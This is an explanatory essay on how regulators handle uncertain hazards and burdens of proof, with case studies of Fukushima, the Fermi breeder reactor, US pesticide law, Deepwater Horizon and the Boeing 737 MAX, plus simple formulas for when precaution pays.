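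The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings over a year and a half, beginning in early 1972. The transcript filled more than 22,000 pages and showed that the AEC's experts disagreed with one another. According to Walker and Wellock, the final rule made some small but important changes to the interim one. That suggests the AEC's technical judgment in 1971 had been reasonable, but outsiders could not have known this at the time, and the secrecy probably harmed the agency more than the test results would have.

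Everyone in this dispute argued mainly about the sudden break of a large pipe. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and let the coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut the flow to a trickle. Regulators and the industry had done little research on small leaks and operators' mistakes.

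### The tsunami warnings at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ordered the first reactor for its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966, it planned for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The figure came from the waves after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights. TEPCO used it to calculate a height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, then raised pumps and made buildings watertight, as it recounts in *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011).

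That July the government's earthquake research body warned that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had assumed in its estimate that no such earthquake would happen there. Scientists had little data on past tsunamis along that part of the coast, but a rare event may be missing from a short record. By the rule of three, forty years without a tsunami reaching the plant's buildings would have ruled out only rates above about 7 per cent a year.

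The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2006, after the government revised its earthquake guidelines, the agency asked every utility to check its existing plants against them by June 2009. The check had to cover tsunamis that were very unlikely but could reasonably be expected to hit a plant during its lifetime.

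In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) uses testimony from later trials to reconstruct what TEPCO did next. Around December 2007 its civil engineers decided to apply the 2002 warning. In the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood at 10 metres. The engineers began to study a breakwater and a sea wall.

Their managers were less convinced. Masao Yoshida, who ran the department, later told investigators that "academics can say it's possible as much as they like", but that this was not enough reason to design for it. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, thought that protection against such a wave was unrealistic. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 warning. TEPCO would keep its existing estimate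 until the society reported. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart".

TEPCO had some reason to ask for more research. It has described the 15.7-metre figure as a trial calculation for reference, and nobody had observed the kind of earthquake it assumed off Fukushima. Okuyama accepts that managers may overrule specialists after weighing cost and other engineers' opinions. But the old estimate also rested on an assumption about earthquakes that nobody could observe, and TEPCO kept using it while it sent the new one away for study. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the engineers' view. One of Takao's staff expected the study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of nothing that contradicted the warning.

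The delay then became a reason for more delay. In July 2009 the tsunami engineers tried to get other departments to work on protecting the plant. The height of the water was still undecided because TEPCO had sent the question out for study, and a manager asked whether they could really expect busy manufacturers to work on the problem before it was settled.

By then, geologists had been studying traces of the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, Associated Press, 2012) reports that in June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had not discussed Jogan and said, "I find it unacceptable." Also in 2009, a panel at the safety agency advised TEPCO to consider simulations of the Jogan tsunami that gave heights of up to 9.2 metres, according to the news report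 *TEPCO procrastinated even after tsunami threat shown*. TEPCO replied that the event was too uncertain.

In February 2011 an official at the agency told Takao that it might issue an instruction to TEPCO, depending on what the earthquake research body said in its next assessment. On 3 March TEPCO and other utilities met the officials who were drafting that assessment. TEPCO asked them to change a passage that could suggest earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. Five days later a new draft said there was not enough data to tell whether they had. That statement may well have been accurate, but Okuyama objects that a company with an interest in the wording had asked for the change in private.

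TEPCO gave the agency a briefing paper on tsunami risk on 7 March. The paper included academic projections of up to 10 metres and promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, the agency's head of earthquake safety, said he had not seen these estimates before. He recalled telling TEPCO that it needed to respond quickly if the numbers were right. A TEPCO spokeswoman later pointed out that the agency had given no order, and said, "None of the findings were conclusive." The tsunami of 11 March flooded the plant to about 14 metres and knocked out power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

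Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Much of what it found concerns the handling of evidence:

- Since 2006 the agency and TEPCO had both known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.
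- The agency did not publish its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences or keep records of them, so outsiders could not check them.
- The agency adopted the civil engineers' method as a standard without examining whether it was valid, although power companies had been improperly involved in drawing it up.
- In 2009 it accepted an interim earthquake report that covered the reactor building and only seven of many other important safety installations. TEPCO privately moved its own deadline for the full check to January 2016.
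- TEPCO used a biased probability calculation to argue that a large tsunami was unlikely. It also argued that probability methods were too uncertain to use for tsunami safety, and gave this as a reason to wait.

The last of these is a double standard, since TEPCO relied on probability when the answer was reassuring and rejected it when the answer might not be. Similarly, the agency told the utilities that they need not plan for a total loss of power because it was so unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the documents that showed this.

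The commission worked without the testimony about 2008, most of which became public only at trials between 2017 and 2019. TEPCO and the government's investigation blamed the loss of emergency power on the tsunami, but the commission thought the earthquake might already have damaged the first reactor. It accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami, the less foreseeable event, to avoid responsibility. The commission could not prove the earthquake damage because nobody could enter the reactor building where the equipment was, and it asked for further investigation.

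Japanese courts have been more favorable to the government. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026). On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka reached the same conclusion in a case brought by 221 evacuees. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen, but held that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had used its powers over the company. Zhang (2026) reported the ruling for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* and said the evacuees would appeal.

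The courts and the commission were answering different questions. A regulator can handle warnings badly even if a better regulator could not have got a sea wall built in time. The rulings make it harder to say that the agency's leniency caused the disaster, but they do not explain why the agency kept no records of its tsunami evaluations.

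## Checking who has to prove what

While TEPCO waited for the civil engineers to study the tsunami warning, its reactors at Fukushima kept running. Nobody had to decide this, because the reactors would run until somebody ordered a stop.

Most disputes over a new harm have a default, either to keep using the technology or to stop, and the side the default favors can win without proving anything as long as nobody settles the question. The default can matter more than the formal burden of proof. A law may require a manufacturer to prove that its product is safe, but a company that can keep selling until it loses its last appeal has little reason to hurry.

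### Finding the default

Officials seldom announce the default, but it is usually easy to find in the paperwork. In a permit, a reader can find it by checking what the holder may do immediately and what it may do only after another decision. For example, a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed a company to pour concrete but not to load fuel.

When an agency has a deadline, it matters what happens if the date passes without a decision. If the FAA's space office misses its 180-day limit, the rocket stays on the ground. Old pesticides, by contrast, stayed on sale when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed its deadline. In 1972 Congress gave the EPA four years to re-examine every pesticide already on the market. The EPA didn't finish in time, and in 1978 Congress told it only to work as fast as was practicable. After little progress, Congress set up a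 nine-year programme in 1988, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (Fisher, Winik and colleagues, 1994). Many old chemicals therefore stayed on sale for 16 years or more before anyone checked them against the 1972 standard.

A conditional approval lets an activity begin before the applicant has provided all the evidence. Since 1978, Congress has allowed the EPA to register pesticides conditionally when some of the data are still missing. Such an approval can be sensible, but a reader should find out which step the applicant cannot take until it meets the condition, and what result would count as failing to meet it. The condition has little effect if the applicant can do everything it wants in the meantime.

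### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The design was much more advanced than the two that other companies had already proposed. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it meets air or water, would cool the reactor. In November 1955, part of the core of the AEC's own small breeder in Idaho had melted within two seconds during an experiment.

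The AEC's panel of outside reactor experts reported on 6 June in a letter that Mazuzan and Walker quote at length. The panel had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at that site, but it also found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the company could operate it there without danger to the public. The company hoped to start up in 1959 or 1960, and the panel doubted that enough information would be available by then unless the AEC expanded its research on breeders. With so little evidence on either side, much depended on what the AEC would allow before more was known.

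Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the panel, understood that this was a choice about risk as well as a technical question. He thought the experts should take the most conservative view of the danger and leave the commissioners to "decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept". He expected experiments to settle the known problems. He worried more about surprises, which in a new technology could be "matters of apparently trivial detail", and thought the best protection was to build a prototype first.

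Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had meanwhile made it awkward for the AEC to deny the permit. On 28 June a congressman suggested to him that the company did not intend to build the reactor any time soon. Strauss, who wanted to show that private industry was making progress, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend the ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The AEC later refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, even though Harold Price, its head of licensing, had already given the company a copy.

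Price's staff agreed with the panel that the information was insufficient. They recommended the permit anyway because the company had promised to do many of the tests the panel wanted, and the staff expected the results to be good enough. Price told the commissioners that everyone agreed on the known safety problems and disagreed only about how optimistic to be.

The commissioners voted in early August. Harold Vance, a former car company executive, gave the majority's reasons. He admitted that they "ordinarily would not do" this without first being satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and said he would have opposed the permit otherwise. Strauss and Willard Libby agreed with him. Thomas Murray voted against the permit after the panel's chairman told him that his own view had not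 changed. At Vance's urging, the commissioners called the permit "conditional", although every construction permit was already conditional under the AEC's rules.

Vance was weighing a nearly certain delay against a danger he thought engineers would probably remove. This was more reasonable than it may sound, because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down. If the company failed to satisfy the AEC later, it would lose its money, but nobody would be hurt.

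Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. Their reasons were partly political, since organised labour wanted the government to build reactors itself, but they also had a serious argument. They said the AEC needed to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation, because once the company had spent its money there would be "irresistible pressure" to let the reactor run. The commissioners called this "quite absurd", since the company had known from the start that it might never get an operating licence. They allowed construction to continue during the case and did not issue their final ruling until May 1959.

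A federal appeals court ruled for the unions in 1960, by two votes to one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, so the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that engineers might solve the problems "in the very process of construction itself". Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. By the time of the ruling, the company had filled the reactor's main cooling system with sodium, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi*, a summary of the site's history.

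The company received its licence for high-power operation in December 1965, after more than two years of tests at low power. In October 1966, while the operators were raising the power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission records no abnormal release to the environment. The reactor restarted three years and nine months later, and in November 1972 the company decided to close it permanently.

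The plate was a safety feature. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that the designers added it late, as part of a structure meant to spread out molten fuel if the core melted. The operators had seen unusually high temperatures in June and August but suspected faulty instruments. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry. In *Meltdown Proof* (2013), he put the loss of coolant flow to the two assemblies at about 97 per cent.

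Brooks had predicted this sort of accident better than the panel as a whole, which had worried mostly about how a breeder's core behaves as it heats up. But the accident does not show that the AEC was wrong to allow construction. The gradual start-up the panel had asked for may have helped to limit the damage. The AEC also does not seem to have rushed to rescue the company's investment, since five years passed between the filling of the cooling system and the high-power licence.

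### Pesticides from 1947 to 1972

The breeder's owners needed the AEC's permission before they could load fuel, but under the pesticide law of 1947, a manufacturer could start selling even if the government objected. The law required companies to register their products with the Department of Agriculture, which also promoted farm production. Fisher and colleagues explain that the department could not refuse or cancel a registration. If it told a company that a product broke the law, the company could insist on a "registration under protest". The government could seize products with false or inadequate labels, but only by making a case against goods that were already on the market.

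In 1964 Congress gave the department power to refuse new products and cancel existing registrations. Large (1973), in *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, notes that once the department ordered a cancellation, the manufacturer had to prove that its product met the law's requirements. But the manufacturer could keep selling the product in the meantime. It had 30 days to object, and could then ask for a review by a committee of scientists and, after that, a public hearing. The department could stop sales during these proceedings only by finding an "imminent hazard to the public" and suspending the registration.

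| Situation | Who had to make the case | Sales in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Any product, 1947 to 1964 | The government | Continued |
| New product after 1964 | The manufacturer | Could not begin |
| Existing product under a cancellation order after 1964 | The manufacturer | Continued |
| Existing product suspended as an imminent hazard after 1964 | The manufacturer | Stopped |

Congress had moved the burden of proof for products already on sale, but they still stayed on the market by default. Much still depended on how willing the department was to start proceedings and how quickly it pursued them. In November 1969 the House Committee on Government Operations criticised the department's record in a report entitled *Deficiencies in administration of Federal insecticide, fungicide, and rodenticide act*.

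Two chemicals illustrate the problem. In November 1968 the department told GAO, Congress's auditor, that it planned to consult other agencies and medical experts about lindane, an insecticide that people used in vaporising devices. It cancelled those products the following April, citing GAO's report. It was slower with the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. In autumn 1970 The New Republic reported that the main producers had filed protests in May and that the department still had not formed the scientific committee to hear them. The department had refused to act on range and pasture land, which accounted for 60 per cent of the chemical's use. It thought a warning to farmers to keep cattle away for a "reasonable" time after spraying was enough.

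In a case about the insecticide DDT, a court had to decide whether it could review an official's delay. Five environmental groups had asked the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel every product containing DDT and to suspend sales in the meantime. He issued cancellation notices for four uses, invited comments on the others and did nothing about suspension. He argued that there was no decision for a court to review because he had not formally refused. In 1970 Judge David Bazelon, who had voted against the Detroit permit ten years earlier, rejected this argument. Large quotes his ruling that a court can review inaction when it "has precisely the same impact on the rights of the parties" as a refusal. When the case returned to the same court, the judges added that any "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety should lead to a cancellation notice, which would oblige the manufacturer to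 defend the product.

The new EPA took over pesticide regulation in December 1970, and on 14 June 1972 its head, William Ruckelshaus, banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT in the United States. The decision was controversial because Edmund Sweeney, the official who had presided over seven months of hearings, had found that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that farmers still needed it for some purposes. Ruckelshaus, working from the same record, stressed that DDT lasts for years, builds up in the food chain and had caused tumours in laboratory mice, and that farmers had other insecticides. Critics have complained ever since that a political appointee overruled the man who had heard the witnesses. Ruckelshaus had the legal authority to do so, and a federal appeals court upheld his order in 1973. Some later critics also blamed him for malaria deaths abroad, but his order applied only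 within the United States and allowed manufacturers to keep exporting DDT.

Sweeney and Ruckelshaus disagreed about some of the facts, including the damage to wildlife. But much of their disagreement was about how much proof of harm to require when the chemical would be hard to remove from the environment.

Later that year Congress told the EPA not to register pesticides that caused "unreasonable adverse effects" on the environment. It also made cancelling or suspending a product more expensive, because the EPA had to compensate companies and others for stock they could no longer sell or use. Fisher and colleagues report that Congress largely removed this duty in 1988.

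### How likely a harm must be before acting makes sense

Officials often say they will act once the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on what is at stake, and a short calculation gives a first estimate.

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would completely prevent a harm of size *H*. Without the precaution, the harm has a probability *p* of happening. Doing nothing then costs *pH* on average, while acting costs *C* whether or not the danger was real. Acting is cheaper on average when *pH* is greater than *C*, which means when

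*p* > *C*/*H*.

If the harm would be 200 times as costly as the precaution, the precaution is justified once the probability of harm exceeds 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. An official who waits until the harm is "more likely than not" uses a threshold of 50 per cent. That threshold would be right only if the harm were twice as costly as the precaution, so the official is in effect treating the harm as 100 times smaller than it is.

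If officials act on such small probabilities, most of their precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. At exactly 0.5 per cent, the harm would not have occurred in 199 cases out of 200, even without the precaution. This is uncomfortable for officials, and false alarms have costs, but the formula already includes those costs in *C*.

The British cattle disease shows how the formula can support one precaution and rule out another. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm to people would have been worth £300 million. Compensating farmers for their sick animals would have cost £1.5 million, so destroying those animals would have been justified if the probability of harm was above 0.5 per cent, and calling the risk "remote" would not have shown that it was lower. Slaughtering nearly the whole national herd would have cost at least £12 billion, or 40 times the value of the harm, so no probability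 could have justified it.

The formula requires someone to put the cost and the harm on the same scale, which is hard when one is money and the other is lives. It counts a pound lost by a manufacturer the same as a pound lost by a bystander. It also uses averages, although a government might reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Both *p* and *H* may be guesses, and an advocate can get almost any threshold by choosing a large or small enough *H*, so officials and their critics should both state their figures. The formula also assumes that the precaution works perfectly and that the choice is between acting now and never acting. These two assumptions are often wrong, but it is easy to adjust for them.

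**Partial prevention.** If the precaution prevents only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eH*). Destroying visibly sick cattle would have missed infected ones that still looked healthy, which would have stayed in the food supply. If it had prevented half the harm, the threshold in the example would have been 1 per cent, and if it had prevented a tenth, 5 per cent. *C* should include any new danger the precaution creates. One of the main substitutes for DDT, methyl parathion, was much more immediately poisonous to farm workers, and the plate that blocked the coolant in the reactor near Detroit had been installed to make a meltdown less dangerous.

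**Learning during a delay.** Suppose a study will settle the question in a year, and a fraction *q* of the harm will happen, or become unavoidable, before it reports. Someone who waits pays for the precaution only if the danger turns out to be real, but then also suffers the early part of the harm. Waiting therefore costs *p*(*C* + *qH*) on average, and acting now is better when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *qH*).

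With *H* still 200 times *C*, the threshold is about 5 per cent if a tenth of the harm would happen during the year, and 33 per cent if only a hundredth would. So waiting can be right even when the possible harm is very large, provided the harm develops slowly and the study reports on time.

This calculation assumes that a precaution incurs the whole of *C* at the start, but officials can often lift a precaution later, as when they suspend a pesticide during a hearing and then allow it back on sale. If a year's suspension costs a tenth of *C* and prevents a tenth of *H*, the threshold falls back to 0.5 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the precaution would be hard to undo.

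When damage is irreversible, *q* may be much larger than it looks. The first known human victims of the cattle disease had probably caught it years before doctors recognised the illness. If nearly all the harm becomes unavoidable before anyone can confirm it, waiting for confirmation gains almost nothing and the threshold returns to about *C*/*H*. But when a precaution is irreversible, such as slaughtering a herd, a government has more reason to learn what it can first.

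The Detroit permit looks fairly good by this reasoning. While the reactor had no fuel, *q* was practically zero, so the AEC could let the company build and learn more about breeders without putting the public at risk. But construction raised *C*. A refusal in 1956 would have ended the company's plans and lost the AEC some time, while a refusal after construction would have wasted a finished power station. If *C* rose tenfold, the threshold would have risen from, say, 0.5 to 5 per cent, and honest commissioners who reasoned this way would have accepted ten times the risk. Douglas was right to worry about this, even if the AEC resisted the pressure in the end. The commissioners could have reduced that pressure by writing down, before the company started building, which test results would make them refuse the operating licence.

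## Testing whether the promotion mandate is to blame

Harold Vance voted for the reactor near Detroit partly to avoid delaying an important programme, so the AEC's promotion mandate clearly affected that decision. The effect of such a mandate is harder to judge in other cases. Regulators with nothing to promote also miss dangers, so failures by agencies with dual mandates don't by themselves prove that the mandate caused them.

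### Five explanations

Officials may play down a harm because their duties conflict, because politicians want them to, because the industry has won them over, or because they lack the staff or money to investigate it. They may also have made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they usually leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
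|---|---|---|
| Conflict between duties | Officials weigh safety against the industry's growth in their own papers, and safety work suffers while promotion does well | Both kinds of work go equally badly, or different people did them and hardly met |
| Pressure from politicians | The agency becomes more or less lenient as governments, laws and budgets change, while its duties stay the same | The agency stays lenient after politicians ask for caution |
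| Capture | Officials take gifts or jobs from companies and favour them even against politicians' wishes | The agency regularly imposes rules that the industry fights |
| Lack of staff or money | Inspectors miss visits, backlogs grow, and both shrink when the budget rises | Staff found the problem and managers set it aside |
| Honest error | Private estimates match public statements, and outsiders with the same information reached the same view | Officials knew of a danger that they left out of their statements |

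### Why measurable work tends to win

Economists have a theory of how one duty can harm the performance of another even when everyone involved is honest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they could measure and reward output, because most jobs include several tasks and rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest.

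Suppose a government can count the drilling leases an official sells but cannot tell how much the official's inspections reduce the risk of a blowout. The official is conscientious and does some of both without a bonus. If the government starts paying a bonus for leases, the official will spend more time on leasing and less on inspections. Let *B*₁ be the value to the public of one more hour of leasing, *B*₂ the value of one more hour of inspection, and *k* the hours of inspection lost for each hour added to leasing. A bonus for leasing makes sense only if

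*B*₁ > *kB*₂.

If an hour of leasing is worth $100, an hour of inspection is worth $150, and *k* is 0.8, each added hour of leasing gains $100 but takes away 0.8 hours of inspection, worth $120. The government should then pay no bonus for leases, even though it can count them perfectly. The value of *k* depends on the work. If selling leases teaches the official things that make inspections easier, *k* can be negative, and rewarding leasing also improves inspection. This is a mathematical version of the argument the AEC's lawyers made in the 1950s for keeping safety staff close to the laboratories.

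Government agencies rarely pay bonuses for leases, but they get attention, praise and bigger budgets for results that politicians can see. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied the theory to agencies and concluded that they will systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. He stressed that this can happen without capture. His main example, the US Forest Service, must look after recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife, and some observers have accused it of putting timber first. The conflict can also arise without a duty to promote an industry. Biber cited the Food and Drug Administration, which must make sure that new drugs are safe and also review them quickly. The days a review takes are much easier to count than the injuries that a slower review would have prevented.

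If the theory is right, agencies that both regulate and promote should do well at whichever task is easier to measure, usually promotion, and badly at the other.

### Scores for 144 American agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget scored almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. In his Harvard dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) used the scores for 1,062 programmes to compare 144 agencies. He used only the part of each score that measured, from 0 to 100, whether a programme had achieved its goals, and he gave bigger programmes more weight in an agency's average. He classed an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

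| Type of agency | Number | Mean goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| All unmixed agencies | 106 | 56.9 |

Mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the rest. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. When Carrigan allowed for the agencies' budgets and political leanings, the gap was about 9.5 points. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same government department, which should remove many differences in leadership and subject matter.

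Mixed agencies did perform worse, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. If they had been sacrificing regulation to do something else well, as critics of dual mandates would expect, they should have scored clearly higher on the other programmes.

This result is stronger evidence against a simple trade-off than against Biber's version of the theory. The budget office scored programmes against the agencies' written goals, and people tend to write down goals they can measure. An agency could meet its target for the number of inspections while its inspectors became less thorough, and the scores might not show it.

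Carrigan also tested whether mixed agencies scored lower because their staff were confused about the agency's purpose. In surveys of federal employees in 2006 and 2008, about 29 per cent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. Accounting for this confusion shrank the gap in scores by only 14 per cent, and by almost nothing when he compared agencies within the same department. He suspected that much of the remaining gap came from the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work. Complexity alone does not seem to explain it, since agencies with most other combinations, such as research with grants, did not clearly score lower. The exception was agencies that combined direct services to the public with other work, which scored 11 points lower.

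There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The budget office worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with a conservative reputation got higher scores. The difference between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior accounted for about 11 points, more than the penalty for being mixed. Carrigan adjusted for this, but the pattern makes the scores look less like a neutral measure of performance. Only 11 of his agencies did nothing but regulate, so he was mostly comparing mixed agencies with agencies that do not regulate at all.

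The study is limited as a test of promotion mandates mainly because it grouped together all regulators with other work, whether that work was helping an industry grow, doing research, making loans or grants, or running a service. It is therefore decent evidence that regulators with other jobs tend to do worse, but weak evidence about promotion in particular. It also cannot show that splitting a mixed agency would raise its scores, because Congress may have combined the jobs that were hardest to begin with. Carrigan (2017) expanded the work into a book and argued that giving a regulator competing missions can still be better in some cases than separating them.

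### The offshore regulator before Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, regulated safety on such rigs. It also sold the drilling leases and collected the government's share of the oil revenue.

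Many people blamed this combination. The presidential commission on the spill wrote that the service had from the start "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The Chemical Safety Board's 2016 report on the well, *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4*, has a section on "The Safety Versus Revenue Conflict". In *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Honigsberg (2011) traced the spill to May 1982, when Interior Secretary James Watt gave the new service both offshore regulation and revenue collection. He thought disaster was inevitable from then on. By 2010 the service was collecting about $13 billion a year. It had 60 inspectors for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf, or one for every 63.

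There was also evidence of capture. Interior's inspector general reported in 2010 that employees in the service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals, tickets, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies until about 2007. One employee explained that nearly all the inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. Hogue (2010), in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*, warned against confusing this with a conflict of mission. Gifts are a problem with particular employees and offices, while conflicting missions can affect a whole agency's priorities. The two may need different remedies, since a regulator responsible only for safety could still hire inspectors from the same towns as the people they inspect.

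Carrigan examined the service's history and found little support for the claim that collecting revenue had weakened safety. Watt created the service because its predecessor, a scientific agency, had been failing to collect several hundred million dollars a year in royalties. To stop scientists from neglecting the accounts again, the service kept revenue collection well apart from its offshore work. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly around the Gulf. In 2008 less than 1 per cent of the service's accounting and budget staff were in Louisiana, where more than two-thirds of its engineers and investigators worked. The offshore staff often failed to pass on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were bending safety rules to raise revenue.

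Critics had also pointed out that Congress let the service fund part of its budget from the money it collected. According to Honigsberg, this money often covered 40 to 50 per cent of its discretionary budget from 1998. Carrigan replied that the money came from rents on leases that were not yet producing oil, and that Congress fixed the amount in advance. Approving wells quickly would have ended those rents, so if the arrangement had any effect, it should have made the service slower to approve drilling.

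The combination of leasing and safety is a better suspect. The same offshore division did both, because two separate agencies had coordinated them badly before 1982. Carrigan accepted that this could have put safety at a disadvantage, but he argued that politicians and the public decided which side won. The service had the same duties throughout its existence, while the demands on it changed a great deal:

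- Offshore regulation came up in 21 congressional hearings at which the service's staff testified between 1982 and 1993, and in none between 1998 and 2009.
- Until 1996 Congress cut the budgets for leasing and for finding oil faster than the budget for regulation. After that it raised them faster.
- In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases. Over the next five years the average depth of oil production in the Gulf increased more than four times as fast as in the five years before.
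- In 2006 Congress ordered the service to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for leasing within a year.
- In 1991 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that they would put the environment ahead of economic growth. By early 2010 slightly more of them chose growth.

This is good evidence about timing, since duties that stayed the same cannot by themselves explain why an agency's priorities changed. But it does not show that the duties were harmless. Politicians who wanted more oil could pressure a division whose managers were already responsible for both leasing and safety. Carrigan had no separate safety agency under the same pressure to compare it with, so his account cannot show whether one would have resisted better.

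Promotion could still be to blame under his explanation, because a law ordering an agency to lease 8.3 million acres in a year is itself a promotion mandate. If he is right, most of the pressure came from Congress and the White House, so dividing the agency would have removed less of it than reformers hoped.

Lack of resources and honest error probably contributed as well. The offshore division had almost 1,100 employees in 1983 and 853 in 1997. It had about the same number in 2009, when companies were drilling in much deeper water. Offshore spills had also fallen, from almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970 to about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". He was describing the recent record correctly, but a short run of good years is weak evidence of the risk of rare and very large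 accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

If a duty to promote makes a regulator lenient, removing that duty should make the regulator stricter. Congress came close to testing this in 1996, when it removed the promotional language from the FAA's mandate after Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked it to re-examine the agency's two roles, as Lunken recounts.

The change was only partial. Federal law still required the FAA's administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and in 2009 Biber listed the FAA among the agencies with conflicting goals. But Congress had made clear that safety came first, so the FAA's later conduct is a useful, if imperfect, test.

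On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that this software existed. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order reminding crews how to switch off the motor that the software controlled.

In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because pilots now had instructions, the analysts expected all but about one crew in 100 to respond correctly, and Boeing was already working on new software. The FAA regarded the estimate as a reason to require a permanent fix, but thought its order to pilots was enough protection until the fix was ready.

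The estimate of 15 crashes makes this look less defensible than it was. It covered the decades that the fleet would fly, which comes to roughly one crash every three years, and a fleet of the thousands of aircraft that Boeing expected to sell. Only about 350 were in service that winter, so at the same rate per aircraft, the chance of another crash during six months of waiting was about 1 per cent.

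But the same arithmetic should have made the FAA doubt its estimate. Airlines had flown the MAX for only 17 months before the first crash, with an even smaller fleet. At the projected rate, the chance of a crash in that time was also about 1 per cent, yet one had happened. Either Lion Air had been very unlucky or the true rate was much higher. The new instructions might have explained the difference, but only if they worked, and the FAA was relying on an assumption about how well frightened crews would follow them.

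On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor as the FAA's order advised, but they could not correct the aircraft's trim by hand and switched the motor back on. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March it had found no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft the next day, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

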